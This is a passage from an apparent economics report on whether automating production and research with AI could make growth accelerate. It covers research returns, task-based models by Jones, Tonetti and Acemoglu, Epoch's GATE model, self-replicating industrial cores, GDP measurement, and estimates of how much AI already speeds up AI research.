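Estimates of σ and 1 − φ can be used in this condition only if they refer to the same measure of technology. Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of workers and machines together. A 1 percent rise in that productivity raises output by 1 percent, so σ is 1. If λ is also 1, the condition is that returns to research plus α must exceed 1. With returns of 0.32, α must be above 0.68.

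Some models instead express all progress as an increase in the effectiveness of workers. In that case σ is about 0.65, labour's weight in production today. But 1 − φ also falls in proportion, from 3.1 to 2.0, so the threshold for α is still 0.68. Combining 0.65 with 3.1 would mix the two measures and put the threshold too high, at 0.79.

The table shows how automating production changes the result when capital does all the research. The last column applies if capital grows as fast as output.

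| α, capital's weight in production | Capital growth that 1% better technology supports | Capital growth that research needs | Growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (roughly today) | 1.5% | 3.1% | about a third of what it was |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 3.1% | about half |
| 0.68 | 3.1% | 3.1% | unchanged |
| 0.80 | 5.0% | 3.1% | almost four times as high |

At today's α, automated research cannot sustain growth with a fixed number of workers. But α rises when machines take over workers' tasks, as in Hanson's model, where labour's weight moves to computers. If machines do all the tasks, α is 1 and the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so growth accelerates for any positive λ and σ, however hard ideas are to find.

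Automating production and automating research therefore reinforce each other. Binder estimates that capital in an economy without workers would grow at 0.32 a year, after allowing for consumption. If a fixed number of people still do the research, technology improves more and more slowly, and the growth rate rises only to about 0.56 after a century. If machines also do the research, the growth rate can double in six or seven years.

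The second case assumes that research has already expanded enough to improve technology by about 8 percent a year. After that, technology improves by 18 percent each time the capital stock doubles. This has the same effect as a learning curve that makes machines 16 percent cheaper per doubling. The formula gives an infinite capital stock after about 13 years, so some assumption must fail before then in this case too.

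### Different outcomes from the same equations

Trammell and Korinek sort the possible outcomes by what AI automates. If it automates only research, the long-run effect can be small. They assume that workers limit production and that returns to research are a third. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

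The short-run effect could be much larger. "Machines Producing Machines" calculates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the number of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. If that pace continued, their capacity would grow 12-fold in three years, though most chips would probably be used for other work.

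The table simplifies their results. "Strong" returns to research are returns above 1.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology improves at a steady rate | Accelerates gradually |
| Production | As above, but land or other resources limit output moderately | Faster but steady |
| Research | Weak returns to research, growing population | Faster but steady |
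| Research | Strong returns to research | Accelerates ever more sharply |
| Research | More researchers cannot push progress past a fixed maximum rate | Faster but steady |
| Both | Almost any returns to research | Accelerates ever more sharply |

Growth can accelerate very slowly. If capital's growth rate is proportional to the level of technology, and technology improves by 1 percent a year, the growth rate takes about 70 years to double.

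Trammell and Korinek also discuss why companies might not pay for faster research. An inventor profits from a better process only until someone finds a still better one. If that happens within months instead of ten years, the inventor may never recover the cost of the research. Cheaper research would offset some of this loss, and governments could pay for research that private companies would not.

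Natural resources could eventually stop the acceleration even if machines do all the work. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, because payments for natural resources make up less than 5 percent of income. But if resources complement everything else and nobody finds ways to use them more efficiently, their share of income would rise until they limit output.

### Where returns to research are higher

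Returns to research differ widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues find that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971, while research effort in the industry rose 18-fold. They estimate 1 − φ at only 0.2 for chips, which implies returns of about 5. If research in other industries contributed to better chips, the true returns are lower. Still, the estimate helps explain why computers became cheaper so much faster than machine tools.

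Automated research might also have higher returns than human research. Companies can copy their best AI researcher, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this decline in ability raises returns from about 0.33 to 0.6. The threshold for α would then be 0.4, slightly above today's value. A single large AI system may also coordinate its work better than thousands of separate researchers.

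Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates returns above 1 for AI software, because software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. At such returns, AI software could improve ever faster on a fixed number of chips. However, the estimate measures research effort only by the number of researchers. Researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments, and if that contributed to the progress, the returns are lower than estimated.

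Better AI software does not directly make steel or gearboxes cheaper. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

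Links between fields can make growth accelerate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 percent better software raises yearly progress in software by 0.8 percent and in chips by 0.3 percent, and that 1 percent better chips raise yearly progress in chips by 0.8 percent and in software by 0.3 percent. Without these links, each field's growth rate would fall over time, because its yearly progress would rise by a smaller percentage than its level. With them, if both fields improve by 1 percent, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so their growth rates increase.

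The six-year result is striking because it requires so little automation outside software. But it comes from what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation, calibrated to recent AI trends, and it depends heavily on the strength of the links. If the links in the example had a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the two fields would slow down even together.

The chip industry creates further feedback loops, since AI can improve chip designs or help build more factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers these loops more likely than software alone to sustain acceleration. They would probably start more slowly, because they depend on physical equipment.

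In earlier work on less complete automation, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, 2022) estimated that if AI spread through research and development, laboratories would accumulate enough computing equipment to nearly double productivity growth. That would be a large change by historical standards, but far from explosive growth.

### Experiments, computing power and physical tests

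*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats computing power for experiments as a separate input to AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary work, and 10 percent for the final training of its products. If experiments and thinking are complements, a million more AI researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting for results.

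Attempts to measure how well researchers can replace computing power have been inconclusive. A better researcher can learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments, so some replacement is clearly possible. But small experiments may not predict what works at full size. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements in AI software helped large models much more than small ones. If that pattern holds, better software would bring little benefit until companies also had more chips.

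AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total cost then falls by just under half, and further improvement in the same process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in such "growth spurts" and to be fastest where a computer can quickly check whether an idea works. AI could therefore become very good at improving its own software without becoming much better at other economically valuable work.

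For machines, the corresponding input is physical testing. The designer of a longer-lasting gearbox has to find out how it wears, and simulation can show only part of this. In an automated economy, test benches and laboratories are capital too, so their number can grow with everything else, but the time a test takes is harder to reduce. If each generation of machines needs six months of testing and is 10 percent better than the last, technology can't improve by more than 21 percent a year, however many laboratories work in parallel.

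Growth would still accelerate under such a limit once machines also do all the production. Capital's growth rate would double every three and a half to four years if it is proportional to technology. The limit would matter more if production still needed workers, because technology would then be the main source of growth.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress would accelerate if companies stopped adding people and chips. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

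1. **Returns to research.** Software efficiency, measured by how little computing a given level of ability requires, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled, which gives returns of about 1.
2. **The effect of better software on AI's abilities.** Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models.
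3. **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the percentage increase in research effort from one more point on the index.

With the first two values, progress accelerates if each point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. This third quantity is the least certain. In an early 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when its effect on productivity was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent threshold.

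Even 9 percent is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which would be less than 3 percent per point. Staff time is only one input to research, so the effect on total research effort would be smaller still. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions research showing that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

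The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent. The fourfold speed-up would then be enough for acceleration, but the 1.55-fold speed-up would not.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful for research. It also means that research inputs are growing faster, which would lower the estimated returns unless progress speeds up too.

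### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of AI models cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. The company has since begun publishing measures of its own research work.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work in the company at any one time.

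If Claude's 26 percent of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, so its share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

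AI could contribute a great deal to research without making progress visibly faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed down. Steady progress would still suggest that the loop was not yet strong enough to produce a clear acceleration.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by checking whether it could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for models released in 2025. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the results are probably less informative about routine decisions.

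AI companies' own tests show that their models have uneven abilities. In the results Cunningham and colleagues summarise, models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but usually failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one study in which AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI weak both at judging what is worth trying and at carrying it out. They caution that test questions differ from the problems of training real models.

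AI companies could fairly easily collect better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and comparing how much progress they make. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would barely help, automating their work would not help much either until companies had more computing power.

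## What slows growth when some work cannot be automated

If people still have to do part of the work of production and research, that part can slow the rest. Even a very cheap input can sometimes do little for growth. A desktop computer, for example, now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth has not sped up. The economist Charles Jones makes this comparison in an article that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises.

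### An economy made of tasks

In 2019, Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones modelled the economy as many tasks, such as pouring concrete, checking welds and negotiating contracts. Output requires all of them. Machines gradually take over some tasks, which then become cheaper. The effect on output depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

If σ is below 1, spending shifts from tasks that become cheaper to those that stay slow and expensive, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease. These slow tasks are "weak links" because plenty of everything else cannot make up for a shortage of them. If σ is 1, every task keeps its share of spending, and making a single task free would raise output without limit. This is implausible for most tasks, since free accounting, for example, would not make it possible to build unlimited houses.

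### Making 80 percent of spending free

Suppose people do all the work at first, AI then makes tasks that account for 80 percent of spending free, and σ is 0.5. Output *Y* follows

1/*Y* = 0.8/*F* + 0.2/*R*

*F* is the amount of work done on the tasks that become free, and *R* is the amount done on the remaining tasks. *F*, *R* and output *Y* all start at 1. When *F* becomes infinite, 0.8/*F* falls to zero and *Y* equals 5*R*. If the same people as before do the remaining tasks, *R* is still 1 and output rises 5-fold. If the 80 percent of workers whom AI has replaced all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, *R* rises to 5 and output rises 25-fold.

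In general, if tasks with a share *s* of spending become free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> when labour stays where it is, and by (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup> when it all moves. For *s* = 0.8, the results are:

| σ | Increase if labour stays | Increase if labour moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5-fold |
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 125-fold | 625-fold |
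| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Most of the gain in output comes before the automated tasks become free. With σ at 0.5 and mobile labour, making these tasks 100 times cheaper relative to wages raises output about 13-fold and cuts their share of spending from 80 to 29 percent. Making them another 100 times cheaper raises output only to 23 times its original level.

These large gains are temporary. If the 25-fold increase took 20 years, output would grow by about 17 percent a year, and growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Growth can stay fast only if machines keep taking over more of the work. If σ is 0.5, workers can move between tasks, and automated tasks cost almost nothing, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Going from 20 to 10 percent raises output by the same factor as going from 100 to 50 percent.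 If the share halved every decade, output would grow by about 15 percent a year.

The gain from automation depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move to the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that if AI did half of all labour's work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost, GDP would rise by only 18 or 19 percent with σ at 0.3. This assumes the displaced workers do none of the remaining work. If they moved to it and did it equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent, even without additional capital.

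Radiology may be a small example of work shifting in this way. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalled that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had advised in 2016 against training more radiologists. There are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti extend the task model and fit it to American data. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

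They use official productivity data for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for farming and four other industries. No official series records which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far each was automated in different years. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks not yet automated each year.

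With σ at 0.3, this rate of automation should raise the productivity of each hour of labour by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. The rate in the data is 2.3 percent, so automation accounts for all of it, with no contribution from people getting better at their own tasks or from other kinds of progress. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in overall productivity since then would not have happened.

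Much of this depends on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results are also preliminary. The February abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, put the lead at 5 points or more, while the March version gives at least 3 across all sectors.

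The evidence for a low σ is better. Jones and Tonetti cite several estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital–labour estimates also include the effect of firms handing whole tasks to machines. Computers' share of business income also suggests a low σ. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power kept growing enormously.

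### A slow acceleration

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They set returns to research at a third, investment at 20 percent of output and population growth at 1 percent a year. People get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year. The table shows two scenarios from the March 2026 version.

| | Machines improve as in private business | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
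|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | almost 10% a year in 2040 |
| Infinite output if machines take over every task | after 2100 | before 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones's May 2026 slides revise that gap up to 15 percent, and growth in the faster scenario up to 13 percent a year by 2040.

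Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number they call Φ. If research spending permanently rises by 1 percent, output per person eventually rises by Φ percent, and part of the extra output pays for more research. If Φ is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates without limit. They estimate Φ at 2.06 for the computer scenario and 0.95 for private business. At 0.95, growth would very slowly approach 19 percent a year. At 0.90 it would approach 9 percent, and just above 1 it would have no upper limit. The estimates are too rough to show which of these outcomes is right.

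Past growth is not much help in predicting future growth either. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, growth in the slower scenario eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, whereas growth explodes if machines take over every task. Yet the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the historical rate of automation is the wrong guide. For most of the past century, each machine did one job, while recent AI can transfer what it learns between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. This is a reasonable objection to the slower scenario. The post also argues that σ, which a later version of the model sets at 0.2, stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes too far, because σ matters for any scarce input. But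 labour does differ from most other scarce inputs, because machines can help to produce the others.

### Can the industries that make machines grow alone?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the same output is used for consumption, new machines and research, so a shortage of nurses also slows the production of machine tools. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but a real machine tool factory does not need more nurses to double its output.

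The January 2026 post *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, whose author has worked as a manufacturing engineer, gives the strongest reply to the weak-links argument on this point. It argues that industries form a network, and that one part of it can multiply if it makes its own inputs. Mines, steelworks, power plants and machine builders could supply one another with all but a few of their inputs and keep growing, "limited only by raw materials" and the speed of their equipment, even if doctors and house builders remained as slow as ever. The post therefore rejects the common argument that automating a share *x* of the economy can raise output by at most 1/(1 − *x*), or 5-fold if *x* is 80 percent, because that limit requires all industries to expand in proportion.

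The industrial revolution is the post's main precedent. Factories needed workers, but farms could not spare them until machines such as combine harvesters took over some of their work. The economy did not need ten times as much food to produce ten times as many manufactured goods.

A commenter replies that almost everything is within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a separate set of industries would have to be as large and varied as a big country's economy. Another points out that nearly every industry also depends on labour. If the world suddenly had twice as many factories, trains and mines, there would be nobody to run the extra ones.

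The author accepts that the 1/(1 − *x*) limit holds until the loops close. But the self-contained core could be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, because most factories make consumer goods. Large countries already contain nearly all the industries the core needs, so its size alone is not a decisive objection. Removing people from all those industries is the harder problem. Ray and Mookherjee's self-replication condition is the same kind of test, applied only to the robot industry.

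### Which inputs must keep up

A slow-growing outside input eventually limits the core's growth, just as the parts a robot factory has to buy limit the factory's, but using less of the input per machine raises the limit. Suppose the supply of an input grows by 5 percent a year and engineers cut the amount needed per machine by 10 percent a year. The core can then grow by at most about 17 percent a year in the long run, even if its factories could multiply faster.

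The limit can take a while to appear. A core that starts with 0.1 percent of the world's chips can double about ten times before it needs them all, if it can outbid other buyers. The post's author therefore thinks the core could start without making its own chips. Eventually, though, it has to make them or find ways to use fewer.

| Input | What has to be true | Possible way around a shortage |
|---|---|---|
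| Assembly, repair and transport | Machines do it all, including awkward jobs | Redesign products to avoid handwork |
| Design and process control | AI can develop new equipment and keep it reliable | Use older, simpler designs |
| Steel, cement, copper and plastics | The core makes them and the equipment for making them | Use other materials |
| Chips and precision parts | The core can make them before outside supplies run short | Use fewer or simpler ones |
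| Sites, permits and patents | At least one suitable country allows rapid building | Build elsewhere or use unpatented technology |
| Medicine, schools and haircuts | The core employs hardly any people | None needed |

Ore, energy and construction time would still limit growth even if the core met all these conditions.

Labour is the hardest requirement to meet. If the core started with a million workers and doubled its output every year with the same labour per unit, it would need 256 million workers after eight years, far more than the American workforce. To keep the number of workers constant, labour per unit would have to halve with every doubling. As long as the core employs people, medicine, schools and haircuts also affect it, because workers who can earn more elsewhere demand higher wages.

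Some of the jobs that still need people are ordinary, such as fitting bundles of flexible wire into electric cars. The post's commenters say robots also have trouble with cloth and sheets of insulation. The author proposes redesigning products to avoid such jobs, by using rigid conductors instead of wires and forming foam inside the product, as refrigerator makers already do. Better robots might make the redesign unnecessary.

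The author considers engineering skill a bigger obstacle, because factories often become less reliable through small, poorly understood changes. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 steps to make. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of machines have no faults. At 99.9 percent per step, only 37 percent do. People now find and repair many such faults, so an automated core needs either very reliable processes or machines that can make the repairs. In January 2026, the author thought AI could already do much of a manufacturing engineer's work but could not yet design mechanical parts.

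*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* adds that economic theory sets no limit on how productive new capital goods can be, so better designs could reduce the need for a scarce input. That is true, but it doesn't show that such designs exist for every input on the list. The reply refutes the claim that any slow industry must slow the whole economy, but engineers would still have to determine whether a core without weak links of its own is possible.

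### Would people want so much?

Even a core that could keep doubling might run out of customers. A reader commenting on *AI industrial takeoff*, a posting of the first part of Binder's series, argues that everything is ultimately made because somebody wants it. If so, the economy could grow only as fast as people's wants, as long as people stay in control.

This limit would probably take years to appear, since Binder expects demand to keep up with output for three or four doublings. But falling prices could discourage investors sooner. If the stock of machines grows by 70 percent a year and demand for their work has an elasticity of 0.5, the price of a machine has to fall by about 65 percent a year, measured in the services its owner wants to buy. An owner who reinvests everything has 70 percent more machines after a year, but together they are worth 41 percent less than the original stock.

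Some buyers would keep buying more machines anyway. A government that wants more weapons than its rival would not weigh the value of extra machines against that of services such as haircuts. Bayesian Investor remarks that the care of dementia patients is not necessary for "expanding Elon Musk's empire", and an owner with such ambitions may want more factories for their own sake. In both cases, growth would depend much more on what a few powerful people or organisations want than on what ordinary consumers want.

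New products can also revive demand. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, assumes that each good can provide only a limited amount of satisfaction. A simple function of this kind is

satisfaction = 1 − 1/(1 + *c*)

where *c* is the amount consumed. Raising *c* from 1 to 10 increases satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.91, and raising it to 100 adds only another 0.08. One unit of an entirely new good would add 0.5. People who have had enough of every existing product may therefore still want new ones. A core that only makes more of the same would run out of demand much sooner than one that also supports research.

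### Would GDP show it?

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If a good's price falls fast enough, its share can shrink even as its quantity grows rapidly. Suppose robot-made goods account for 10 percent of spending and their quantity doubles every year. If their price halves each year, their share stays the same and they add about 10 percentage points to growth every year. If their price falls by three quarters each year, their share halves each year. They then add about 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total stays below 20 points however long the doubling continues.

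*What do GDP growth curves really mean* concludes that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionised. AI may become an example of a revolutionised good that real GDP mostly does not track. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) reports that American AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year, while the computing needed for a fixed level of AI ability has fallen by two thirds a year. Those two rates alone imply about a ninefold yearly increase in what AI can do, and Conversable Economist's own estimate is more than 20-fold. Spending on AI has grown much more slowly.

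The weight of goods in GDP should fall if consumers barely value additional ones, although GDP is then a poor measure of the number of machines. Trammell shows that GDP tracks prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same way at every level of income. Under those conditions, GDP would correctly measure the 25-fold gain from making 80 percent of spending free.

People buy different things as they get richer, and new products keep appearing. In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes more plentiful, people come to spend most of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. GDP ends up lower than it would have been without string quartets, even though people have just as much food, and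 now have music too. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

A boom in machine-making would probably still show up in GDP, because new machines count as investment. The effect on GDP would remain large as long as buyers spent a large share of income on machines. It could fade if machines became so cheap that even an enormous number cost little.

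A measure of welfare that does not depend on the quantity of each good would avoid some of these problems. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) start from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which partly reflects how good they expect the rest of their lives to be. They estimate that lifetime welfare in the United States has risen about 5- to 7-fold since 1940, compared with a doubling by a more conventional method. However, changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point changes estimated welfare growth by one percentage point a year, and one of their main calculations shows welfare falling slightly since 1980. Counts of robots, electricity use and the time factories take to double their capacity would be more direct measures of machines producing machines.

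## Why forecasts of AI-driven growth differ so much

Forecasts of how much AI will raise growth vary widely. At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.5 percent to US output over ten years, while at the high end, some researchers consider growth of 30 percent in a single year plausible. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over, whether capital can then multiply without workers, and whether research speeds up too.

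### Acemoglu's five percent

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used a formula that needs only two numbers:

rise in productivity = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started with the simple office and cognitive tasks that AI should be able to do by the end of the 2020s. They make up about 20 percent of work in the US economy, according to Inc. Russia. Electricity and computers took decades to spread, so Acemoglu assumed firms would automate only a quarter of this work within ten years, or 5 percent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of the automated tasks by 14 percent, productivity rises by 0.7 percent over the decade.

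Acemoglu's preferred estimate of the productivity gain from AI is about 0.55 percent, because most studies of AI at work look at easy, well-defined tasks, and AI should save less on harder ones. Firms also invest more when productivity rises, which brings the gain in GDP to 1 or 1.5 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. The result depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI affects. Even if AI made the affected 5 percent of work free, productivity would rise by only about 5 percent.

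The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and reached a very different forecast, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. They expect AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The low end comes to about 5 percent over a decade, which the formula gives if AI affects 20 percent of work and cuts the cost of that work by a quarter.

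*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, including research. The estimate also doesn't account for machines building more machines. These omissions matter little if AI does 5 percent of all work, since people would still do nearly all the research and machine-building, but they would matter a great deal if AI did most of the work.

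Acemoglu seems to agree. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near. He has since repeated his forecast but called the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. He grants that AI models have improved faster than he expected, but sees few applications that firms can easily adopt. His forecast now depends more on firms adopting AI slowly than on the models being weak.

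### A model in which AI pays for its own expansion

Much higher forecasts come from models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. The model works as a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips, data centres and research on chips and AI software.
2. More computing power trains better AI, which can do a larger share of tasks.
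3. The remaining computing power runs AI workers that do these tasks.
4. Output rises, and part of it pays for the next round.

An imaginary planner who can foresee the results decides how much to invest. The share of tasks AI can do depends only on computing power, adjusted for better software, and with enough computing power, every task becomes automatable.

In the default version of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth rose so early, because the tasks in the model are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

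The formula for making some tasks free gives a rough explanation. At this elasticity, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about 2.5-fold if the displaced workers move to other tasks. Spread over five years, that is 20 percent growth a year. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used, output would rise only 1.7-fold, or 11 percent a year. Much of GATE's early growth may therefore be a one-time gain that arrives quickly.

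The default version forecasts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also tried a version in which investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. In that version, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

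The planner in the GATE model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could do all their work at little cost, bringing full automation forward by only six months would repay that investment. Uncertainty and the lost benefits of research lower the planned investment to 15 percent of world output, still far above what anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho do not know which missing factor explains the gap.

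Forecasts may differ partly because of how models treat physical work. GATE's AI workers can replace people in every task without needing robots, so the model leaves out much of the equipment that automation would require and its growth is too fast. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also describes an omission that makes growth too slow, which is that the model has no technical progress outside AI. Adding it would in many cases make future consumption infinite, and the planner could no longer compare plans. Models of this kind tend to predict that growth levels off after full automation.

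### How Erdil and Besiroglu reach even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weigh three arguments for explosive growth, again meaning 30 percent or more in a year, against nine objections. Their first argument is the feedback between output and research, which accelerates growth under the condition derived earlier. The second needs no progress in technology at all, only a rapidly growing number of AI workers. If an AI worker costs *c* dollars to build, growth reaches 30 percent a year when the economy invests at least this share of its output:

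(*c* / 150,000)<sup>0.7</sup>

Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at about $15,000, the cost of enough computing power to match a human brain at 2023 prices. The required share is then 20 percent, which is normal for a Western country. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, *c* is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The robot body in Binder's estimate adds about $7,500 to *c* for each worker it replaces, which would raise the required share from 20 to 27 percent.

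Their third argument is that a one-time gain can be large enough to produce explosive growth for a while. If people keep 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, an increase of that size takes between 17 and 18 years, so growth would be explosive only if automation took less time than that.

The table shows how they rate the objections.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
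|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains are too tempting for every country to hold back for decades |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely | Output could still rise greatly if people kept some tasks |
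| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Agencies would adapt to such large changes |
| Research is harder than it seems | Very unlikely | More AI workers would be enough |
| People prefer human-made goods | Very unlikely | This affects too small a part of spending |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them replaced labour in general |
| Physics sets a limit | Very unlikely | The economy is far from such limits |

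On regulation, they point to Britain, which banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up on the bans. But an automated steelworks would be harder to hide than a machine in a crate, so the comparison probably understates how well governments could restrict physical production.

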